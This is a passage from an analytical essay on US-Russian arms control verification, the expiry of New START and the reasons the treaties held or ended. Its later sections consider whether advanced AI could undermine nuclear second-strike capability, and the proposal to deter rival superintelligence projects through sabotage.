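Mobile missiles were harder to reconcile with inspection. Satellites could easily lose track of them, which made inspectors more necessary. But a treaty that let the other side follow the missiles everywhere would have made them easier to destroy.

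New START allowed some uncertainty in order to protect mobile launchers. Russia had to name a base for each one and report any transfer to another base, but it did not have to announce ordinary patrols. When the United States announced an inspection, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base. Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough to move launchers out, and that American inspectors saw it happen. The United States could tolerate this uncertainty because a few uncounted launchers would not have threatened its submarines.

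### Monitoring without inspectors

New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia has shown little willingness to readmit inspectors, so proposals for a new agreement have gone back to monitoring by satellite.

Morić and Korda propose keeping New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications but replacing inspectors with "cooperative technical means". Each side would actively help the other's satellites instead of merely promising not to obstruct them:

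- One side would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open the door as a satellite passed overhead.
- Bombers and mobile launchers would carry markings large enough to read from orbit. Launchers could remove or hide theirs before going on patrol.
- Crews would uncover the warheads on a chosen missile so that a satellite could count them. Alternatively, the treaty could assign a fixed number to each type.
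- Guards could lay chains or compacted sand across the roads to warhead stores, so that passing trucks would leave traces for radar satellites to detect.

Technology has made these ideas more practical than they were in the 1970s. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Loading an SS-18 into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass overhead more often than that should catch the work in progress.

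The main technical weakness is that a satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy, so counting the objects on a missile gives only an upper limit on its warheads. A cheater might also put an inflatable dummy in a silo or disguise loading as maintenance. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres were not sharp enough to show whether a submarine's open tubes held missiles. American military satellites can see details of 10 centimetres or smaller, but the US government may not want to publish their images to prove a violation.

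Morić and Korda cite a US State Department judgement of January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring can work. Although Russia had long stopped admitting inspectors, the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not undertaken large-scale activity above New START's limits. This is good evidence that remote monitoring can detect a large build-up. But American analysts could also compare new images with records from nearly a decade of inspections and more than a decade of Russian data, which become less useful as Russia changes its forces. The department still refused to certify Russian compliance, because Russia was withholding the access and information it owed.

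Morić and Korda also argue that refusal to cooperate is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. That sign can mislead, as it did in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even though he had no weapons to hide. A government that declined to open a silo might be concealing a breach, protecting an unrelated secret or protesting about something else.

Better satellites could also revive the old fear of counterforce. Today's satellites cannot watch a mobile launcher continuously once it leaves its base. If they could, cheating with launchers would be much harder, but an attacker could also find the launchers more easily. Russia and China would have good reason to hide their mobile missiles from the satellites meant to count them. The United States has no mobile ICBMs, so it would have less to fear.

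Panda argues that politics, at home and abroad, has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. New START supports this view. Its inspectors had the equipment and the legal right to count Russian warheads until the treaty expired, but Russia would not let them in.

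## What the breaches and endings show about why the treaties held

When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped sending data about its forces but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The end of inspections made it easier to build missiles in secret, so Russia's later conduct helps test why the treaties held. On the stability view, Russia had little reason to cheat, because a few hundred extra warheads could not have stopped the United States from retaliating. But some scholars explain the treaties' survival differently, and others doubt that the treaties restrained either side much.

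### Whose stability?

Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that Washington used the idea of stability in the START talks to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour. In Schelling's version, each side should want the other's retaliatory force to be safe. From the mid-1970s, Cameron writes, American officials applied the idea almost entirely to Soviet weapons. They said that heavy Soviet missiles threatened stability and that new American ones strengthened it. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that even the MX missile's ability to destroy silos was "conducive to stability". He reasoned that the Soviet Union would have to spend money on protecting its silos that it might otherwise spend on more dangerous weapons.

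Soviet negotiators stayed closer to Schelling's version of strategic stability. They wanted both sides to limit accurate new weapons and missile defences, which together threatened their silo-based force, but they mostly failed. START I halved the number of Soviet SS-18s and left the most advanced American counterforce weapons relatively unrestricted. Both governments praised "strategic stability" in the preamble, but Cameron concludes that the treaty followed the American idea of it.

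START II also fits this account, since it would have banned MIRVs on land, where Russia had most of its warheads, while allowing the accurate American Trident II at sea. The American search for advantage may explain what the treaties limited, but the weaker side still needed reasons to keep them. With their economy failing, Soviet leaders probably expected to do even worse in an arms race than under unequal terms. They could also live with those terms because they kept a second-strike capability. Without enough survivable warheads to retaliate, an unequal treaty would have been dangerous to sign.

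*The Purposes of Arms Control*, by John Maurer, allows for this kind of mixture. Maurer traces disagreements about arms control to disagreements about what causes war:

- People who blame arms industries, and the attitudes those industries encourage, want disarmament. They will accept a small treaty as a step towards a larger one.
- People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and think a good treaty should be permanent.
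- People who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means holding those states back and keeping peaceful ones ahead. They value a treaty only as long as it does this.

Each purpose has its problems. Disarmament may remove the forces that deter an attack. Stability requires governments to agree on which weapons are dangerous, and Brown's defence of the MX shows how loosely an official can use the word "stability". Advantage has a weakness as a basis for agreement, since every government is likely to count itself among the peaceful ones.

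Maurer finds that successful treaties usually served several purposes at once, and uses the ABM Treaty as the main example. President Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability was a sound basis for peace, yet signed a treaty that preserved it. Such a treaty depends on a coalition of supporters and can weaken when some members no longer get what they wanted. By 2002 Russia was too poor to build a large missile defence, so American officials who had valued the ABM Treaty as a check on Moscow had little reason to keep it.

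### Did the treaties ask for much?

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned whether compliance is a good measure of a treaty's success. They argued that a treaty should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. If a country plans to build 1,000 missiles, it will comply perfectly with a ceiling of 1,000 without changing its plans. Lowering the ceiling to 500 would change them a great deal, but it would also tempt the country to cheat, so the treaty would need a stronger threat of punishment. Governments that cannot make such threats will mostly sign and comply with shallow treaties.

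Some of the nuclear limits required little change. The United States had stopped adding ICBM launchers five years before the Interim Agreement froze them, and neither side rushed to build after Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986. The INF Treaty required more, since both sides had to destroy missiles they already had. START II would have required Russia to rebuild its land-based force around single-warhead missiles. It never took effect, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a treaty that required large changes without strong enforcement.

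Defenders of the stability view can answer that a government's plans are the wrong comparison because they already take the rival's restraint into account. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States and Russia both designed their current modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed New START's limits. Without those limits, fear might have produced larger plans, as it did when American planners targeted the suspected missile defences around Tallinn.

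Sceptics such as Trachtenberg object that Moscow did not comply with what it had signed. The violations they list include the Krasnoyarsk radar, the second new type of ICBM under SALT II, the 9M729 missile and the refusal of inspections under New START. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee argued that agreements nobody can enforce do nothing for American security. The United States did respond slowly. It took six years to get the Soviet Union to agree to dismantle the radar, and it left the INF Treaty five years after formally accusing Russia of a breach.

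The main reply to the sceptics is that none of these violations threatened the American ability to retaliate. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that debris found early this year confirmed Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. Russia evidently wanted the missile for regional wars, and a secure American deterrent gave it no reason to give up such a weapon. Second-strike capability can therefore explain why the breaches were limited in scale, even though it did not prevent them.

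Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author on the monitoring model discussed earlier, offered another explanation in 2026. She argues that rivals turn to arms control when domestic political change makes them uncertain about each other's intentions. A government sure that its rival is hostile has little use for an agreement, while one that is unsure can gain from limits and information. The INF Treaty followed Gorbachev's rise to power, and START II followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreements fit less well because Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union since 1964. The argument also explains more about when governments sign treaties than about why they keep them.

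These explanations lead to different expectations about what should happen when inspections stop and a treaty ends.

| Explanation | Why the treaties held | What to expect without inspections or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | More weapons would not have let either side escape retaliation | Little or no build-up while each side sees restraint by the other |
| Advantage | The limits suited the stronger bargainer, and the weaker side feared a race | The side that expects to gain from freedom gives up the limits, while the other tries to keep them |
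| Shallow terms | Governments promised what they already planned to do | Little change, whatever the other side does |
| Sceptics' view | Moscow complied only where cheating was risky or useless | A Russian build-up once inspectors leave |
| Domestic uncertainty | Political change made limits and information more valuable | New talks after a political upheaval, fewer while each side feels sure of the other's hostility |

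### New START without inspectors

The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin said Russia would return to full implementation of the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia thus withheld information the United States valued while still observing the treaty's limits, which Russia itself wanted to keep.

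Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. Returning a single missile with two warheads to service could have put Russia over it. The number of deployed warheads also changes when a submarine goes in for long maintenance or a missile moves into storage, and the treaty required Russia to report such changes.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found no large-scale build-up, but judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though it did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened American national security. When American officials raised the matter, Russia repeated its promise to stay within the limits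 and declined to provide information.

American intelligence saw no large increase in Russia's arsenal in the almost three years between the suspension and the treaty's expiry, which counts against the prediction that Russia would build up as soon as inspectors left. A small excess would not have helped Russia prepare a first strike, and might have come from ordinary movements of missiles and submarines. But American satellites could not count every warhead, so the evidence rules out a large build-up much more firmly than a small one.

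Russia may also have lacked the means for a rapid build-up. Its new heavy ICBM, the Sarmat, was due to enter service in 2018. In May 2026, after numerous failures, it made its first known successful flight in four years. Such delays in replacing its old missiles would have given Russia good reason to favour a freeze.

No treaty limited the number of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, so they offer a rough comparison. About five years ago the US military predicted a significant increase in these weapons. Kristensen and colleagues find that the increase has not happened, and estimate that Russia has about 1,794. The US government estimated 2,000 to 4,000 fifteen years ago and now estimates 1,000 to 2,000. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that Russia can refrain from building more weapons without a treaty when it sees little use for them, which supports Downs and colleagues'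 argument.

### After the treaty expired

New START's terms did not allow an extension beyond 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). The two governments would therefore have needed a new agreement or matching promises to keep the limits in place.

As of March, Kristensen and colleagues judged that Russia still appeared to be below the old limits, but their own estimate does not establish this. They put about 892 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles and 704 on its submarine missiles. That total of 1,596 is 46 over the old limit of 1,550 warheads, even before adding bombers. The estimate is drawn from satellite images, official statements and old treaty data, so it is not precise enough to settle a difference that small.

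*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same researchers, estimates that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February. That figure does not show a breach either, because their counts include weapons stored at bomber bases, which New START left out.

There is less evidence about American forces since then. Kristensen and colleagues list the United States among the countries that have decided to enlarge their arsenals, but carrying out that decision takes time. In late October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026) still argued that the Trump administration "would be right" to put more warheads on its missiles, which suggests that it had not yet done so on a large scale. That month, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard 2026) described each American missile submarine as having 20 of its original 24 tubes in operation. The Navy had disabled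 the other four to comply with New START, and Congress had provided $62 million to reopen them starting in March 2026.

Both countries could expand quickly by deploying warheads they already have in storage. The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and from Kristensen and colleagues.

| Force | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | About 400 | Several years to refill 50 empty silos; no firm estimate for the rest |
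| US submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | Many months |
| US bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks |
| Russian ICBMs | About 400 | Several years |
| Russian submarine missiles | 200–300 | Months |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Hours or days |

Loading bombers, the quickest option on each side, would not have broken New START's warhead limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it carried. Adding warheads to submarine missiles would have broken the limit, and either government has had enough time since February to begin. Any rearming of ICBMs would still be at an early stage. Ten months without a visible surge is therefore only modest evidence of restraint.

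These additions would do little to help an attacker. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads each on average, so a submarine with 20 missiles carries 80 to 100. The warheads on even one surviving submarine would fall within the range McRae and colleagues gave for critical damage to Soviet cities, and adding warheads to its missiles would not help Russia find that submarine.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, told the Senate in February that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States began a race to add warheads. The United States could add at least as many warheads as Russia, according to the estimates in the table. But Russia might still move faster at first, because the American modernisation programme is short of people and money. If American officials shared this fear, they would have more reason to keep the limits.

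### Moscow's offer and Washington's answer

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer included no inspections. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his administration had still not formally replied when the treaty was about to expire. On 5 February Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

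American and Russian representatives had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. Liang notes that the Kremlin confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did. The Associated Press' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026) also reported this. On 17 February RFE/RL quoted Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, as saying of a reported gentlemen's agreement, "I know of no such agreement." Yeaw also said that Washington had rejected the Russian offer, and he called New START a "bad deal".

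Lavrov's promise comes close to a self-enforcing agreement, except that the other side has not agreed to it. Russia would keep the limits because it prefers mutual restraint, and drop them if the United States did not reciprocate. A freeze would serve stability, but it would also benefit Russia, which is fighting an expensive war and struggling to replace its missiles. Russia would give up little, and the United States would be unable to deploy more warheads to answer China.

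The United States wanted a broader treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in shorter-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted limits on China's growing arsenal and on new Russian weapons that New START did not cover, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He warned that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president chose.

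Neither government had opened formal negotiations by the autumn. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In February the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had demanded "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia before any dialogue on strategic stability. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Russia had softened its position or wanted the United States to take the blame.

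The joint declaration of 19 November came from a summit of the American, Russian and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) confirms that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

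In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any cuts. Kimball reports that in early December there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China, and proposes that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces as a first step.

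### China and a treaty for two

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 nuclear warheads, with more in production. That is roughly a seventh of Russia's stockpile and a sixth of America's. China refuses to join talks on cuts while the gap is so large. A freeze would lock in its inferiority, as an early freeze would have locked in the Soviet Union's in the 1960s.

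American officials are more concerned about how large China's arsenal will become. The Pentagon has estimated that China may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, cites an earlier Pentagon projection of 1,500 by 2035 and argues that extending New START would have been foolish (NIPP, 2026). If China deployed all 1,500 while New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 each, Russia and China together could deploy 3,050, against 1,550 for the United States.

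Whether the United States needs to match the combined total depends on what it wants its weapons to do. If it wants to retaliate against cities and industry, its submarines can do that whether Russia, China or both attack first. If it wants to destroy Chinese missiles before they are launched, each new silo needs more American warheads. If China has 300 new silos, aiming two warheads at each would take 600 warheads, or 39 percent of the old limit, before planners assigned any to Russia. China's new silos therefore make a two-country limit much harder to accept for a government that plans to destroy missiles before launch than for one that plans only to retaliate.

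A third nuclear power also complicates the response to a breach, because a state cannot arm against one rival without alarming the other. If the United States deployed 600 more warheads because of China, it would exceed the limits that Lavrov made a condition of Russian restraint. Russia might then expand too, even though neither country had cheated the other first. This problem does not arise in the two-player game described earlier, where each side's response affects only its rival.

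China would need something in return for joining a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists suggests Washington could give up the most ambitious parts of Golden Dome. China also ties nuclear talks to other disputes, and in 2024 it suspended the talks over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an analyst at the International Crisis Group who thought China had done well in Shenzhen partly because it avoided committing to three-way negotiations.

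### How the treaties ended

The treaties ended for different reasons, and usually for more than one. START I is missing from the table because it ran its full term and the two countries soon replaced it.

| Limits | Main cause of the ending | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1986 | Politics: President Reagan had long opposed the treaty | Soviet breaches; disputes over monitoring |
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Third powers: fear of missiles from Iran and North Korea | Technology: hope that missile defence would work |
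| START II, 2002 | Politics: Russia renounced it when the ABM Treaty ended | Deep cuts that weighed heavily on Russia |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | A Russian breach that the two sides could not settle | Third power: China's missiles; monitoring: inspections had ended in 2001 |
| New START, 2023–2026 | Politics: the war in Ukraine | Third power: China; monitoring: Russia refused inspections |

Poor monitoring was seldom the original reason a treaty was breached or ended. Russia stopped New START inspections because of a political quarrel, although the inspection methods still worked. The INF Treaty gives a stronger case for blaming monitoring, since inspectors might have clarified the 9M729's range if they had still had access. Technology mattered mostly because of what leaders expected from it. The United States left the ABM Treaty to pursue missile defences it had yet to build.

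None of the treaties ended because one side had lost its second-strike capability. Both sides could still retaliate in 1986, 2002, 2019 and 2026, so secure forces were not enough to preserve a treaty. Such forces reduced what a cheater could gain, but also what either side would lose if the limits ended.

In the earlier example, with T at 5, C at 3 and R at 1, a treaty could survive a delay of six rounds. Now suppose secure forces make extra weapons almost useless, so that T is only 3.1 and R is 2.9. The treaty could still survive a delay of six rounds, because the gain from cheating and the loss from a race have shrunk by the same proportion.

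But the second treaty is much easier to upset. If a war, an election or a third country's missiles made complying slightly less attractive, C might fall from 3 to 2.8. The first treaty can still survive a delay of five rounds. In the second, C is below R, so the government would rather race than comply and has reason to leave openly. Second-strike capability made the nuclear treaties safe to sign and breaches less dangerous, but it also meant that governments lost little by abandoning the treaties.

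## Whether a state behind in AI could still impose unacceptable costs

During the Cold War, a superpower that fell a few hundred missiles behind could still destroy its rival's cities, so neither had much to gain by cheating on a treaty. Cheating on an agreement on advanced AI would be similarly unrewarding only if a state that fell behind in AI could still do its rival unacceptable harm. Some governments might rely on their existing nuclear weapons to threaten that harm. Under a proposal published in 2025, states would also threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

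Both ideas respond to the fear that one state will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, while its rivals have nothing comparable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a state would gain one just by being first. If progress is fairly continuous, the leader might have to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could narrow the gap by copying or stealing its models.

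### What nuclear retaliation protects

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed AI and nuclear deterrence in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Following Schelling and Jervis, they argued that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run greater risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has had little success forcing Russia or North Korea to give way on matters they consider vital.

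Nuclear weapons would still be a poor punishment for breaking an AI limit, because a government is no more likely to start a nuclear war over a forbidden AI model than over fifty extra missile launchers. But they can limit how the cheater uses its lead. If it can't conquer or disarm its rival however good its AI becomes, it has less to gain from cheating (the payoff T). It might still gain a lot by pulling ahead in industry, espionage and conventional weapons, but the rival would survive to respond.

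This protection lasts only as long as the rival can retaliate. AI might help an attacker destroy the rival's weapons before launch, cut them off from the leaders who would order their use, and intercept any that were fired back.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals that travel well through air. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds more noise every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. An AI system might combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that scan for surface wakes to find a submarine that human analysts would miss.

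The side hiding can use AI too. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AI will speed up the old contest between hiders and finders without ending it. For example, underwater drones could imitate missile submarines, and false images could mislead software that analyses satellite pictures. Winter-Levy adds that Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where their navies can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors.

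An attacker also has to find nearly all of a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers at once. In the table, a hypothetical country has ten missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on land, and the attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines and all 100 launchers |
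|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would still probably miss at least one. If it missed a submarine, it could face as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The conclusion that it would probably miss one assumes that it finds or misses each weapon independently. If it relies on one new detection method, its chance of destroying them all depends mostly on whether that method works, and it can't test the method against a whole fleet without alarming the other side.

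Former American officials disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said he did not think the oceans would soon become transparent enough to expose submarines. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, replied that the United States could not count on hiding vessels hundreds of feet long even for the next five to ten years. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

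McGuire has a good argument for planning against a breakthrough, but he does not say which sensor would produce one, and even he would keep building the next American missile submarine. The Cold War partly supports both views. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it was never good enough to destroy them all.

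Mobile launchers look more exposed than submarines, since satellites can photograph them and governments already have many images to train software on. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search or bombard. But a country can hide launchers in tunnels, cover roads with netting or build decoys, all without matching its rival's AI. If it has 100 launchers and adds 300 convincing decoys, an attacker that fires two warheads at each possible launcher needs 800 warheads instead of 200.

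### Disrupting command and intercepting survivors

A state that loses contact with its forces may be unable to retaliate even if its weapons survive. According to Lalwani, the American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or find weaknesses in software. It would do little against bunkers 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying them.

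Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker would have to get into some of the world's best-protected networks and stay there unnoticed. It could rehearse only on a model of a system it did not fully understand. Even a complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it. A short disruption could still give an attacker more time to hit launchers.

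An attacker could also rely on missile defence to stop the weapons that survived its attack. AI could predict the paths of incoming warheads and help distinguish them from decoys, but the software would need good data on those decoys. A rival could withhold the data or stage misleading missile tests. It could also use weapons that missile defences do not cover, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The interceptors would take years to build, and the rival's satellites could see the work.

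### What a large lead might change

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that such obstacles will last. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive, but that AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to find submarines and launchers, drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to a first strike.

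The argument depends on the cost of an interceptor relative to a missile, the same ratio that led McNamara to give up on nationwide missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, while the lagging state's missile still costs $1 million. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would only make the two weapons equally expensive, and a country that fired two interceptors at each missile would still spend twice as much as its rival.

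Pimpale's evidence on costs comes partly from two rocket companies. Research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration for another 21 or 22 percent. If AI made all of that work free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by about 50 to 70 percent. A tenfold reduction would therefore require much cheaper production as well. Pimpale expects production costs to fall somewhat, because design and testing make up most of the price of many aerospace parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

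A smaller saving could still endanger a country with few weapons. In the earlier missile defence example, 100 interceptors stopped all but three or four of the 40 missiles that survived a first strike. The leading state could build that many even if they were not cheap. China, with about 600 warheads, therefore has more reason than Russia to worry about an American lead in AI.

Speed matters as well as cost. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the other side can adapt. If the advantage grows faster, the lagging state may be vulnerable for a time. It would see new satellites and interceptors and have time to build decoys, but it might never notice that its rival had better software for analysing the intelligence that rival already collected.

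Even in that case, a president would have to stake the country on a machine having found every weapon. Lalwani doubts that any president would accept the machine's results without question. Armed forces also usually take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to develop it. These are good reasons to expect caution, though it would depend on the judgement of a few leaders in a crisis.

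The leader might also settle for destroying most of a rival's weapons. Many academic strategists think this is little better than destroying none, because the remainder would still do unbearable damage. Ten percent of China's arsenal would be about 60 warheads, within the range that McRae and colleagues thought would do critical damage to the United States, if all of them could reach it. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way could value AI tools that find most of a rival's missiles.

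Fear of such tools could cause trouble before anyone builds them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state which loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike early. It might also build more warheads, move its launchers faster or let junior officers order a launch. Winter-Levy accepts that these steps would make accidents more likely while preserving deterrence. Beliefs about AI can therefore do damage whether or not they are correct. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, centres on the relation between actual and believed progress.

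For now, the evidence favours Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Rehman. A country with several submarines at sea and many mobile launchers would probably keep its ability to retaliate unless its rival gained a large lead very quickly. Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection of their own.

### Threatening the AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would make nuclear retaliation useless. They reason that a state would be in danger whether its rival controlled a superintelligence or lost control of it, so the state would try to disable the project before either happened. If every major power expects its rivals to do this, none has much reason to rush for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the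 leading AI powers.

The threats in their proposal escalate from spying to covert interference, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A state might also threaten assets unrelated to AI. They think such threats are credible because the largest AI projects need huge numbers of chips in a few places that are hard to hide or defend. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still attack the project.

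The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What prompts it to act | An attack it can usually detect | A judgement that the project has become too dangerous |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's cities and industry | Each side's AI projects |
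| What has to stay secure | Retaliatory forces | The ability to observe and disable the rival's project |
| What the offender loses | Much of its population and economy | The project, and more if the conflict spreads |
| If the state acts too late | Its surviving forces can still retaliate | It may have no effective response left |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. For the same reason, they say, it matters little whether the victim of sabotage can tell who was responsible, since the prospect of losing the project can deter a state either way.

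The comparison with MAD is still useful because it shows how much MAIM depends on timing. A nuclear power that misjudges a warning can still retaliate from its submarines, but a state that relies on MAIM may get only one chance to act, and must do so while the danger is still only predicted.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve MAIM, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used the ABM Treaty to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. States would agree not to fortify their largest data centres and would build them far from cities to limit casualties in an attack. They would also tell each other in advance which projects they would not tolerate.

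### Knowing when to act

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may not see the danger in time, or may see danger where there is none. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much and leave no visible trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials and companies with a model that had needed far less money and equipment than its American rivals. AI development is also spread over many laboratories, and spies sent to measure a rival's progress could steal its methods too.

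Rehman contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the result. A superintelligence would leave no fallout to collect, and its own developers might take some time to recognise it.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts raise an alarm in 90 percent of the years when the danger is real and in 10 percent of the years when it is not. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is only 32 percent. Yet a government that thought domination ten times as bad as a needless attack would attack at any probability above 9 percent, so it would act on the alarm even though the alarm was probably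 false.

The rival can figure this out too. It might hide its work, which would further weaken the evidence. Arnold also fears that the rival might strike first, in the spiral that Schelling described for surprise attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that open discussion of limits would at least reduce the confusion. They also propose a line that states should not cross, an "intelligence recursion", which means AI research done entirely by AI systems. The original paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give such a process months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They cite another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks it might take only days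 or weeks.

A deterrent has to work despite these dangers, even though MAIM's supporters did not create them. The proposed line is weak because a company can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, so outsiders may not see when AI stops assisting people and starts replacing them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step looks large enough to justify an attack.

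Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. But a government can easily avoid attacking a power grid. A government that wants the benefits of AI but does not know which research its rival will tolerate could cross the line by accident.

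### Making the threat believable

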